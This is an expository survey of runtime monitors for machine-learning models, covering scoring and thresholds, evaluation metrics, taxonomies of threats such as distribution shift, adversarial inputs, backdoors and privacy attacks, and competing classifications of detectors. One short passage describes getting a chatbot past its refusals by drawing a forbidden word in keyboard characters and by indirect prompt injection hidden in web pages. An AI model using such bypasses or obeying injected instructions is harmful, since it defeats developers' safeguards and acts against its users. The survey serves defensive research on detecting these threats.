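# Runtime Detection of Threats to Machine-Learning Models: A Taxonomy of Methods

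## What a runtime monitor does

A runtime monitor accepts or rejects a machine-learning model's predictions while the model is in use. The model is a mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer has adjusted to fit examples, called the training data. Once deployed, it receives new inputs, and some of its predictions are wrong. An unknown kind of object may appear, fog may blur the camera image, an attacker may alter it, or the model may fail on an ordinary input. The monitor should raise an alarm on such inputs early enough for the rest of the system to take a safer action.

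Most of the research concerns perception, the step in which a car, drone or aircraft turns camera images and other sensor signals into an estimate of its surroundings. The standard example is an image classifier, a model that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list.

### One image through a classifier

Suppose a classifier sorts road images into pedestrian, cyclist and car. It receives each image as a list of numbers, the brightness values of the pixels. The classifier is a neural network, which Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, write as a composition of functions, one per layer, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. Each layer consists of units, or neurons. In the simplest design, a unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and replaces a negative total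 with zero. If the incoming values are 0.2 and 0.9 and the weights are 1.5 and −1, the total is −0.6 and the unit outputs 0. This output is the unit's activation for the image. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed.

The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. A function named softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

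With logits of 4.0 for pedestrian, 2.0 for cyclist and 0.5 for car, softmax gives 0.86, 0.12 and 0.03 (they add up to one before rounding). The model predicts the class with the largest value, here pedestrian, and researchers usually call that value the model's confidence.

The formula guarantees only that the numbers are positive and sum to one, so 0.86 may not be the chance that the answer is right. A photograph of a deer would also get three values summing to one, because the list has no entry for "none of these". Cheng and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a classifier on handwritten digits and then giving it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It assigned about 4,000 of them to a digit with a confidence between 0.95 and 1.

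A monitor can observe a network's inputs, hidden layers or outputs. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) describes monitors of all three kinds, which run in parallel with the network and leave it unmodified. In the road example, an input monitor might check whether the image is far darker than anything in the training data. A hidden-layer monitor might compare the activations with those from training images of pedestrians, and an output monitor might look for low confidence or for a pedestrian who vanishes between two video frames.

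A monitor's position matters because networks trained on the same data can still behave differently on new inputs. A check on the raw image can run before the network does, but it contains no information about that network's weaknesses. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of methods than Schotschneider and colleagues do. It includes comparisons with other sensors, such as a laser scanner, and networks trained to reject uncertain cases.

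### A score and a threshold

A runtime monitor must rely on indirect evidence of errors because the correct answer is not available at runtime. Conventional monitoring software can often measure a system's state and compare it with a rule, but a camera-based system has no independent record of whether a pedestrian is really there. Cheng and colleagues list several signs of error: disagreement with a redundant sensor, conflict with domain knowledge such as the laws of motion, inconsistency over time, and abnormal behaviour inside the network.

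The usual monitor condenses its evidence into a single number, the score, and compares that number with a cut-off, the threshold. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, define the result as a binary classifier whose task is to filter out unsafe predictions. If the score $s(x)$ of an input $x$ rises with suspicion and $\tau$ is the threshold, the monitor is

$$m(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (reject)} & \text{if } s(x) > \tau \\ 0 \text{ (accept)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

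One of the simplest scores is one minus the confidence, which is 0.14 for the pedestrian image. The monitor accepts this prediction if the threshold is 0.4 and rejects it if the threshold is 0.1.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes the common way to produce the score. During training, developers fit the monitor to the data that trained the network, usually by recording what the network's features look like on those data. At inference, when the network is in use, the monitor rejects inputs that differ too much from that record. Statisticians call this a one-class classifier because it learns only from examples of normal cases. Developers use only normal cases because nobody has a representative collection of failures that have not happened yet. Dang and colleagues add that developers who did have examples of the coming threats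 would normally put them into the network's own training data. Some monitors do learn from past failures, however.

The same design works for language models, which generate text piece by piece. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, scored the output at every step and raised an alarm the first time the score fell below a fixed threshold. In one experiment, they monitored Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model, as it solved mathematics problems. When they tolerated false alarms on roughly 30% of correct solutions, the monitor caught more than 90% of incorrect solutions using scores from a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps. It caught about half using the language model's own word-by-word probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to obtain, and tuning the threshold could not make up for the less informative score.

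### Assurance before deployment

Developers have other ways to gain confidence in a model, most of which they use before deployment. In testing, they run the model on labelled examples and count the errors. In formal verification, they try to prove that it satisfies a stated property for every input in some range. In robust training, they train it on corrupted or hostile inputs, hoping it will handle similar ones later. None of these methods indicates whether a particular prediction is wrong once the model is in use.

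They also run into limits peculiar to machine learning. Ferreira and colleagues point to the lack of a specification (nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like in pixels), the opacity of the models, and an input space too large to cover. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and the car industry, discusses a classical statistical bound on how far a model's error in operation can exceed its error on the training data. Using that bound to keep the gap to about one in 100,000 requires around 10<sup>15</sup> examples for a model with a complexity measure of 100,000, which is typical of deep learning. Tighter bounds exist for some cases, but the engineers found no tractable way to link error rates on a dataset to error rates in the world.

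An error rate may be too high even when it is known exactly. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that fails once in 1,000 encounters. In a city with one obstacle a minute, it would fail 0.06 times an hour, or about once every 17 hours. For commercial aircraft, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) cites a benchmark of one in a billion for "extremely improbable" events.

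A monitor adds a layer of protection to a model that has already passed its tests, and the monitor itself needs offline testing too. Schotschneider and colleagues say that a monitor cannot replace rigorous offline testing, and Hobbs and colleagues likewise warn against using a safety mechanism as a substitute for some confidence in the system it guards.

### From safety rules to learned monitors

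Runtime monitoring originated in dependability engineering, the discipline of building systems that keep working, or fail harmlessly, when parts of them go wrong. It was later applied to neural networks. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system could do this using only the aircraft's state and a way to recover it, without diagnosing what had gone wrong with the pilot.

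Simplex is a standard layout for systems with a runtime monitor. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes an advanced controller that normally runs the machine, a simpler baseline controller that stands by, and a decision module that switches to the baseline when the machine is about to leave its safe region. Because engineers certify the baseline and the decision module in advance, the advanced controller can be as complicated as its designers like.

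The rules in such monitors can be very simple. A mobile robot must not hit a person, so its monitor compares the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle with the distance the robot needs to stop. At 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second each second, the robot needs 1 metre to stop, so the monitor must act before the obstacle is that close. This margin is essential because a collision can become unavoidable before it happens. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. A rule can also be too strict. Keeping the robot still would prevent it from hitting anyone, but would also stop it from doing its job. LAAS-CNRS, a French research laboratory, therefore built a tool for deriving safety rules that also accounts for how much the system can still do under them.

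Rules of this kind depend on readings with a direct physical meaning, which pixels lack. Ferreira and colleagues use the example of an emergency braking system that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle ahead. A laser measures the distance to both but cannot tell them apart, and a car that stopped for everything would be close to useless. The camera image does contain the difference, but no threshold on the brightness of individual pixels will extract it. That takes a neural network, which is the component the monitor is meant to check.

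*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes hand-written rules about a network's internals as opaque. For example, a rule that unit 212 should stay below 3.5 has no evident connection to the safety of a landing aircraft. Engineers therefore turn to monitors that learn statistical patterns from data.

A learned monitor lacks much of the simplicity that makes a traditional monitor verifiable and therefore trustworthy, since it is itself a statistical model that makes errors. Delseny and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the reliability of detectors for unfamiliar inputs or abnormal activations was not guaranteed. In 2024, Ferreira and colleagues still found conflicting experimental results and could not say which techniques worked best. They would keep traditional monitors for the sensors that suit them.

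### After the alarm

At a minimum, a system can respond to an alarm by discarding the prediction. That may be enough for a photo-sorting program, but a moving vehicle still has to do something in the next second. The Simplex layout is useful here because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the backup does not have to match the advanced controller's abilities. It only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety.

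For systems that steer by camera, though, even a modest backup is hard to build without machine learning, because it must also locate objects. Ferreira and colleagues report that the default responses are to hand control to a human driver or to brake hard. A handover is dangerous when the driver has only seconds to react, and an emergency stop can be dangerous on a motorway. Milder responses include switching to a backup sensor or giving a vaguer answer, such as "vehicle" when the model's output is split between car and truck. Schirmer and colleagues suggest halting a language model's output, passing it to a stronger checking model or calling in a human reviewer. Developers can also store the rejected inputs, label them later and retrain the model, which may prevent future emergencies but doesn't help during the current one.

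Any of these responses can come too late. If a car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, its camera delivers ten frames a second, and the monitor needs five frames to flag a problem, the car covers about 14 metres before the brakes engage. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify, for every monitored condition, the signal, the threshold, the required response with a deadline, and the authority responsible for resolving the event.

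### Counting good and bad alarms

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, argue that a good monitor should make the system safer without reducing its availability, meaning its ability to carry out its mission. To measure either, evaluators need labelled data to identify which predictions were wrong, and they then count the outcomes. Here a positive is an input that the monitor rejects, although some papers use the opposite convention. The table shows an invented test on 1,000 images, of which the classifier gets 100 wrong.

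| | Prediction wrong | Prediction correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitor rejects** | 80 true positives | 90 false positives | 170 |
| **Monitor accepts** | 20 false negatives | 810 true negatives | 830 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of wrong predictions that the monitor rejects, 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Precision is the share of rejected predictions that were wrong, 80 out of 170, or 0.47. The false positive rate is the share of correct predictions that the monitor rejects, 90 out of 900, or 0.10. Accuracy is misleading here because this monitor makes the right decision on 890 images out of 1,000, while a monitor that never raises an alarm would be right on 900.

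Precision also depends heavily on how often the classifier errs. Suppose a better classifier gets only 10 images in 1,000 wrong, and the monitor keeps its recall of 0.80 and false positive rate of 0.10. The monitor then catches 8 errors and raises 99 false alarms, so its precision falls to about 0.07.

All these figures are calculated at a single threshold. Lowering it catches more errors but also rejects more correct predictions. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers plot recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, known as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic). AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. If two wrong predictions score 0.9 and 0.4 and three correct ones score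 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the wrong prediction scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means every wrong prediction scores higher than every correct one.

Most papers on monitors report AUROC. Dang and colleagues note that a high AUROC suggests a good threshold exists but does not ensure that anyone can find it before deployment.

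## The threats a monitor may be built to catch

A threat is a kind of input or event at runtime that can make the model fail or let someone misuse it. The wrong predictions in a monitor's test can have very different causes, such as fog or a deliberate attack. A monitor that catches one kind of error may miss another, so Ferreira and colleagues want its tests to include every threat that a safety analysis identifies.

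### Faults and data threats

Dependability engineers distinguish a fault, which is a cause, from the failure it may lead to. Dario and colleagues adopt three of their categories of fault. Development faults arise while people are building the system, physical faults affect its hardware, and interaction faults come from its surroundings during use. A monitor that receives only images can observe what Dario and colleagues call data threats, inputs that could make the model fail, but it can seldom observe the faults directly. A data threat can reveal a fault that was already present.

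Suppose developers collected no foggy images for a pedestrian detector. This gap is a development fault, but it does no harm on a clear day. A foggy image that later reaches the detector is a data threat, and a missed pedestrian is a failure. If the detector still finds the pedestrian, the threat has caused no failure.

Some faults do not come from the input. A memory error that corrupts a network's weights can cause a wrong output on an ordinary image. Schotschneider and colleagues list one monitor for this kind of silent data corruption. It checks the network's activations because the image contains no trace of the problem.

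### Three sets of inputs

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all possible inputs, $f$ the model, and $\Omega(x)$ the correct answer for input $x$. Guérin and colleagues define the model scope as the set of inputs on which the model is correct:

$$D_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A perfect error monitor would accept every input in $D_f$, the set of inputs that model $f$ classifies correctly, and reject all others. $D_f$ depends on the model, so retraining the network will probably change it, even though the correct label for each image stays the same. Nobody can determine $D_f$ completely, because that would require the correct label for every possible image.

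The in-distribution domain, $D_{ID}$, contains the inputs from the same distribution as the training data. It depends on the data and the task, and is the same for every model trained on them. Researchers dispute how sharp its boundary can be, but by convention they count a dataset's test images as inside it.

A third set comes from the operational design domain (ODD), the specified conditions under which a system should work. The European aviation regulator's definition includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. For a system that finds runways in camera images, Dario and colleagues specify clear daylight without fog or rain and a fully visible runway with distinctive markings. The aircraft must also be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away along its track, with its wings tilted by no more than 10 degrees. The images that meet these conditions are the ODD's counterpart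 in $\mathcal{X}$.

Dario and colleagues draw $D_{ID}$ and $D_f$ as overlapping regions inside the ODD, which gives three classes of data threat:

- An ODD violation lies outside the ODD.
- An out-of-distribution (OOD) threat lies inside the ODD but outside $D_{ID}$.
- An in-distribution error lies inside $D_{ID}$ but outside $D_f$.

The nesting is a choice, and real data may not fit it. When Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images of a public runway dataset against the permitted range of aircraft positions and angles, only 7,868 (about 64%) fell inside. They removed the rest before training, because otherwise a forbidden approach angle would have counted as in-distribution.

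*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines "model scope" differently from Guérin and colleagues, whose older definition depends only on whether the model's answer is correct. In the 2026 paper, an input is out of model scope if the network's internal representation lacks the features that its final stage relies on, even if the prediction is correct.

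### Six threats and what decides them

An **ODD violation** is an input from outside the specified conditions. An aircraft four nautical miles from the runway violates the specification above even if the runway is clearly visible and the model locates it perfectly.

**Novelty** means that the input's true class is not one of the model's classes, as with the deer photograph given to the road-image classifier. The model cannot give a correct answer for such an input, so the input always lies outside $D_f$. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the recovery action must not depend on getting a better estimate from the model later.

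**Covariate shift** is a change in the form of the inputs that leaves their correct labels alone. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, write it as

$$P^{tr}(X) \neq P^{te}(X), \qquad P^{tr}(Y \mid X) = P^{te}(Y \mid X)$$

where $tr$ stands for training, $te$ for the data met later, $X$ for inputs and $Y$ for labels. Some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the right label for any given input stays the same. Ferreira and colleagues name two sources, failing sensors (stuck pixels, electronic noise) and changed surroundings (snow, fog, nightfall). A backup sensor or software that removes noise may help against either.

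The formula describes whole distributions, so one foggy photograph is not enough to establish a shift. A monitor that checks inputs one at a time can only assess whether each image would have been unusual in the training data.

**Semantic shift**, as Ferreira and colleagues define it, covers objects of a known class with unusual attributes or in unusual settings. They concede that it could count as a special case of covariate shift but keep it separate because the remedies differ. Adding a second camera wouldn't help, since it would photograph the same unusual object, and there is no noise to remove.

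An **adversarial input** is one that somebody has deliberately altered or composed to make a model fail. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues call the use of such inputs against a deployed model an evasion attack in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the latest edition of the attack taxonomy AI 100-2 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The change is often too small for a person to notice, but researchers have also used visible changes, defeating a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers and face recognition with printed spectacle frames.

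An **in-distribution error** is a wrong prediction on an input that resembles the training data. Such errors are common even in good models. Ferreira and colleagues cite a top accuracy of nearly 91% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, or about nine errors per 100 test images. Dang and colleagues point out that a trained model usually gets some of its own training images wrong, so even an input identical to a training image may not get a correct prediction.

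These definitions do not divide the inputs by a single principle:

| Threat | What decides whether an input belongs | Can the prediction still be right? |
|---|---|---|
| ODD violation | The written specification | Yes |
| Novelty | The model's list of classes | No |
| Covariate shift | Statistics of the input's form | Yes |
| Semantic shift | Statistics of the input's content | Yes |
| Adversarial input | Somebody's intent | Yes, if the attack fails |
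| In-distribution error | Statistics, together with the outcome | No |

Because the criteria differ, an input can meet several of them at once. In the runway experiment, for example, a foggy image violates the ODD because the specification excludes fog, and it is also a typical covariate shift. Dario and colleagues tested their OOD monitor on test images with artificial fog added, although their own definition restricts OOD threats to inputs inside the ODD. They did this because the dataset has no weather records, so their ODD monitor checked only the aircraft's position and angles, which the added fog did not change.

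Papers also disagree about how to classify adversarial inputs. Dario and colleagues treat them as a source of in-distribution errors, presumably because a nearly invisible change leaves the image looking like the training data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lists them as an example of covariate shift. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) count them as OOD data in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, while Ferreira and colleagues give them their own category. The separate category seems the most useful for designing a monitor, because an attacker, unlike fog, may adapt to the detector.

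### Conflicting uses of "semantic shift"

Many authors use "semantic shift" for what Ferreira and colleagues call novelty. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses it to mean the appearance of classes absent from training. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) presents semantic and covariate shift as independent axes. An unknown bicycle is a semantic shift, and familiar objects at night are a covariate shift. Dario and colleagues use "semantic shift" more broadly, to cover new classes, new attributes and odd interactions between objects.

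Two cases show how the definitions differ: a dog shown to a model with no dog class, and a pedestrian in winter clothes shown to a model trained on summer data.

| Source of the definition | Dog, no dog class | Pedestrian in winter clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | Novelty | Semantic shift |
| Dario and colleagues | Semantic shift | Semantic shift |
| Tamang and colleagues; *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*; *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*; *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* | Semantic shift | Covariate shift |

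Tamang and colleagues come close to describing the last cell with their example of covariate shift, a dog in a raincoat against a dark background when the training images showed dogs sitting in front of grass. A detector with excellent published results on "semantic shift" may therefore never have been tested on a known object with an unusual appearance.

*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) departs further from the others. It splits an image into low frequencies, which carry the broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies, which carry edges and fine grain. It defines semantic shift as a change in the distribution of the low frequencies while the fine detail that goes with them stays about the same, and covariate shift as the reverse. An advantage of this definition is that a computer can measure the shift without labels. But brightening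 a whole photograph evenly changes its low frequencies and leaves its edges alone, so the definition seems to make this a semantic shift, whereas Guérin and colleagues, like most researchers, use brightness as a standard example of covariate shift.

Tamang and colleagues describe semantic shift as the arrival of new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, but their formula, $P^{tr}(Y \mid X) \neq P^{te}(Y \mid X)$, also covers cases where no new class appears and the correct answer for a familiar input changes. Naveed and colleagues call this concept drift. For instance, a pattern of card payments that used to be legitimate may become typical of fraud. In the notation above, $\Omega$ has changed, so $D_f$ shrinks although the model and its inputs are the same as before. Detecting this change requires fresh labels, because examining the inputs or activations would not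 reveal it.

### Four hard cases

Ferreira and colleagues illustrate their categories with four road scenes, and each becomes less clear-cut on inspection.

Suppose a dog crosses the road in front of a car whose segmentation model, which assigns every pixel to a class, was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with no class for dogs. The model must give the dog's pixels a wrong label, so the dog is a case of novelty, but it need not be statistically unusual. If the training images had included unlabelled dogs, a monitor fitted to those images would rate the scene as normal. Whether the model's output counts as an error also depends on the kind of model. An object detector, which draws boxes only around the classes it was trained to detect, would be formally correct to draw none around the dog, even though the car should still brake.

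An image of an overturned truck is a semantic shift for a model that has a truck class, because a correct answer exists and the image may be sharp and well lit. Ferreira and colleagues cite a 2020 news report about a Tesla that crashed into an overturned truck. If the system's specification excluded roads blocked by accidents, the same image would also be an ODD violation.

**Pedestrians wear winter clothes.** For a detector trained in summer, this is again a semantic shift, but winter also brings snow and low sun, which are covariate shifts. Whether the scene violates the ODD depends on whether the engineers specified year-round use. The same image can also change category after retraining. If the developers add winter photographs to the training set and the retrained detector still misses someone in a thick coat, the miss is an in-distribution error.

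Black lines on a road are adversarial if an attacker painted them so that a car would mistake them for lane markings. Lines of tar left by a repair crew could produce much the same image with no intent behind them, so a monitor can't distinguish the two from the pixels alone.

Real attacks can be just as hard to tell from accidents. Vassilev and colleagues describe an investigation of a commercial detector for phishing pages, fake websites that collect passwords. The investigators found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than using the mathematical optimisation common in research papers. A bad camera lens also produces blurred images.

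Because the categories overlap so much, they work better as a checklist than as a way to assign each input to exactly one category. They help designers decide what to test and what to do after an alarm. For example, a second sensor may recover the right answer if noise caused the alarm, but not if the input was novel, because the model then has no right answer to give.

### Backdoors, model extraction and privacy attacks

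Classifications made for perception systems often cover no attacks beyond adversarial inputs. Schotschneider and colleagues, for example, list three safety concerns: generalisation errors (their term for in-distribution errors), OOD errors and adversarial attacks. Naveed and colleagues, whose review extends beyond perception, add data leakage and model theft. In the much more detailed NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive models by the attacker's goal: disrupting the service (an availability breakdown), forcing wrong predictions (an integrity violation) or obtaining protected information (a privacy compromise). They also record what the attacker must control or know.

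A backdoor is an integrity violation that begins during training. In the first published version, from 2017, the attackers added a small patch to some training images and relabeled those images as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Later researchers used less conspicuous triggers, including natural-looking reflections and, for face recognition, sunglasses and earrings. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at runtime.

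In Dario and colleagues' terms, the planted association is a development fault, and the image with the trigger is the data threat. Such an image is hard to detect for a monitor that learns what is normal from the training set, because that set contains the poisoned images. Under the definition of $D_{ID}$, an image with the trigger may count as in-distribution.

Other poisoning attacks have no trigger. Targeted poisoning corrupts the training data so that the model later fails on a few inputs the attacker chose in advance, which can be ordinary images. Availability poisoning degrades the model's overall performance. This usually shows up as a drop in accuracy, if labels are available to measure it.

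Privacy attacks leave the predictions alone and exploit the information in them. Vassilev and colleagues describe four main kinds:

- In model extraction, the attacker uses the model's answers to work out its structure or weights, or to build a copy that performs about as well. The copy often serves to prepare further attacks.
- In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the data came from patients with a rare disease, a yes reveals a diagnosis.
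- In property inference, the attacker estimates a fact about the whole training set, such as the share of people in it with some sensitive attribute.
- In data reconstruction, the attacker recovers the content of training examples, or something close to it.

In all four, the model may answer every query correctly. Every input then lies inside $D_f$, so even a perfect error monitor would accept them all. Defining the monitor's job as catching wrong predictions can therefore leave these threats undetected. This limit matters less for a camera sealed inside a car than for a model that strangers can query over the internet. Backdoors are still a concern for the car, since its training data may well come from sources that the manufacturer does not control.

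For generative models such as chatbots, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around developers' restrictions on harmful output. One trick is to draw a forbidden word with keyboard characters. A chatbot that refuses a request containing the plain word may comply when the word is drawn. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker instead hides instructions in material, such as a web page, that the model will read while working for someone else.

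### One input or a series of queries

A monitor that examines each input separately can only catch threats that leave some evidence in a single input. For the attacks on predictive models, what there is to observe depends on how the attack works:

| Attack | Evidence available at runtime |
|---|---|
| Evasion | The altered input, and sometimes the queries used to develop it |
| Backdoor | The input that contains the trigger |
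| Energy-latency attack (inputs that slow the service down for others) | Long processing times or an unusual load |
| Model extraction | A series of queries |
| Property inference and data reconstruction | A series of queries, if the attacker lacks the model's weights |
| Membership inference | Queries about particular records, each of which may look ordinary |

Evasion can leave both kinds of evidence. An attacker with no inside knowledge may send the model one version of an image after another, using its answers to decide on the next change. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Hundreds of near-copies in a row would look suspicious, even though any one of them might pass as a slightly noisy photograph. But the attacker can also develop the image on a substitute model and then use it against the real one, because adversarial inputs often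 work on more than one model. Some methods build the substitute without querying the target, so the monitor can catch the attack only when the finished image arrives.

Membership inference is even harder to notice. A widely used method exploits the fact that training reduces a model's loss, a measure of how far its output is from the correct answer, on the training examples. The attacker submits a record, computes the loss from the model's output and concludes that the record was in the training set if the loss is below a threshold. This can take just one query per record, and each query is a genuine, unaltered record.

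A monitor also needs a series of inputs to detect gradual change in the surroundings, even though no attacker is involved. If a camera lens gets slightly dirtier each week, each image may look normal next to the last, but the average over a month may be far from the training data. Naveed and colleagues note that engineers track changes in the inputs and in the mix of predictions as stand-ins for accuracy.

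Vassilev and colleagues mention limiting the number of queries and detecting suspicious ones as defenses against model extraction, but warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get around both. An attacker who already has a copy of the model can study it offline, where no runtime monitor is running.

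## How detection methods have been classified

Researchers have published several classifications that should help engineers find detectors for the threats they have listed, but these classifications sort the same detectors in different ways. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, also knew of no undisputed reference taxonomy of AI anomalies.

Five detectors are enough to show the disagreement:

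- A position check compares an aircraft's measured position with the range in its specification.
- An autoencoder is a separate network that learns to compress training images and rebuild them. The monitor rejects images that it rebuilds badly.
- A softmax-confidence monitor rejects predictions with low confidence.
- A Mahalanobis-distance monitor measures how far an input's activations lie from the typical activations for a class, allowing for how much those normally vary.
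- Activation boxes record the range of values that each monitored unit took on the training data. The monitor rejects an input that takes a unit outside its range.

### Grouping by task

*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reviews 300 papers and divides the runtime methods by task into those that estimate uncertainty (how likely a prediction is to be wrong), those that detect OOD inputs and those that detect adversarial inputs.

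When a model's confidence is well calibrated, about 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Mohseni and colleagues point out that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection has no such requirement. A detector's score can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs very well but be little help in predicting which familiar inputs the model will get wrong.

Within OOD detection, they instead group methods by how each computes its score. They call Mahalanobis distance a distance-based method. They put an autoencoder's reconstruction error with the density-based methods, which estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution. Classification-based methods take the score from a classifier. These include softmax confidence, which is also on their list of uncertainty measures. The overlap is reasonable, since developers use the same number for both tasks.

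*A Survey on Learning to Reject* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar division. Ferreira and colleagues summarise its categories as failure rejection, unknown rejection and fake rejection, which correspond roughly to in-distribution errors, novelty and adversarial inputs. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes only ambiguity rejection, for inputs that could plausibly belong to more than one class, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. Adversarial inputs don't fit neatly into either category, since a model may confidently misclassify an altered image that resembles its training data.

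### Grouping by evidence

Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, sort monitors by the evidence they use to raise an alarm. Some use past experience. For example, a second network may learn from the main network's successes and failures, or a robot may use earlier visits to a place to estimate how well its pedestrian detector will work there, and drive autonomously there only if the estimate is good enough. Other monitors check for inconsistency, such as a pedestrian whom the left camera detects and the right one misses. The remaining group, based on uncertainty, is very broad and includes softmax scores, learned measures of confidence and OOD detection.

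The distinction between inconsistency and uncertainty is hard to defend. Rahman and colleagues put activation boxes under inconsistency because the boxes reveal activations inconsistent with the training data. But an autoencoder also reveals departures from the training data, yet they put it under uncertainty.

The same survey classifies these methods a second way, in a table with 35 entries. Fifteen methods examine the input, 5 the activations and 18 the output; three examine two of these and are counted twice. Methods from the uncertainty group appear in all three columns, so a developer who knows only that a monitor "uses uncertainty" can infer little about the access it needs. The table also separates the 15 explicit monitors, which learn from examples of the model's successes and failures, from the 20 implicit ones, which do not. This distinction is useful in practice because developers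 may lack the examples of failure that an explicit monitor requires.

### Grouping by position

Ferreira and colleagues first divide monitors by how they fit into the system. An internal monitor is part of the model, which is trained to estimate how far its own predictions can be trusted. An external monitor is a separate component that examines the model's inputs, hidden layers or outputs, or compares its predictions with other sensors. Schotschneider and colleagues use a similar division but cover only external monitors. According to *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), Schröder and Schulz use a coarser division between data-level monitoring, which covers issues such as data quality and drift, and model-level monitoring, which covers issues such as performance and confidence.

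A monitor's position affects how it can be built and changed. Changing an internal monitor means retraining the whole model, whereas a separate safety team can build an external one for a finished model. According to Ferreira and colleagues, an input monitor works well if the operational design domain (ODD) is clearly defined and the model is reliable inside it. Otherwise, they prefer a monitor that has information about the particular model.

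Kaakai and Raffi add time as a further dimension. They distinguish nine kinds of monitor, according to whether the monitor examines inputs, internal states or outputs, and whether it checks the present, looks over the recent past or projects a trend into the near future. A check in the present can detect an output that suddenly leaves its permitted range, but detecting that an output has started to oscillate takes several time steps. When they wrote, Kaakai and Raffi had results for only one of the nine kinds, checks on the present input.

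Even a method's position can be ambiguous. Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty by running a network several times with randomly chosen units switched off and measuring how much the outputs vary. Ferreira and colleagues classify it as internal, presumably because it needs suitable layers in the network, but Schotschneider and colleagues classify it as output monitoring, since the evidence is the spread of the outputs. There is a similar disagreement about reject options for some older kinds of classifier. Ferreira and colleagues call them internal because developers train the classifier and the rejection rule together, while Rahman and colleagues report that developers trained the two separately.

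### Grouping by the boundary crossed

Dario and colleagues assign one kind of monitor to each of their three data threats. ODD monitors check whether the specified operating conditions are met, usually with fixed rules and often with readings from extra sensors. OOD monitors compare the input, or additional data about it, with the training data. Out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors check the model's activations or outputs for signs that it is wrong.

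Their definition of OOD monitoring is much narrower than the usual one because it excludes every method that examines the model. It therefore classifies most methods introduced as OOD detectors as OMS monitors. The definition excludes these methods because unusual activations have two possible explanations. If a hazy image of a pedestrian produces unusual activations, the haze may be unlike anything in the training data, or the network may have processed an ordinary image incorrectly. A monitor that doesn't examine the network avoids this ambiguity.

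An autoencoder is also a trained network, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that it may generalise differently from the model it protects. If it reconstructs an image badly, the image may be unusual, or the autoencoder may be bad at reconstructing images of that kind.

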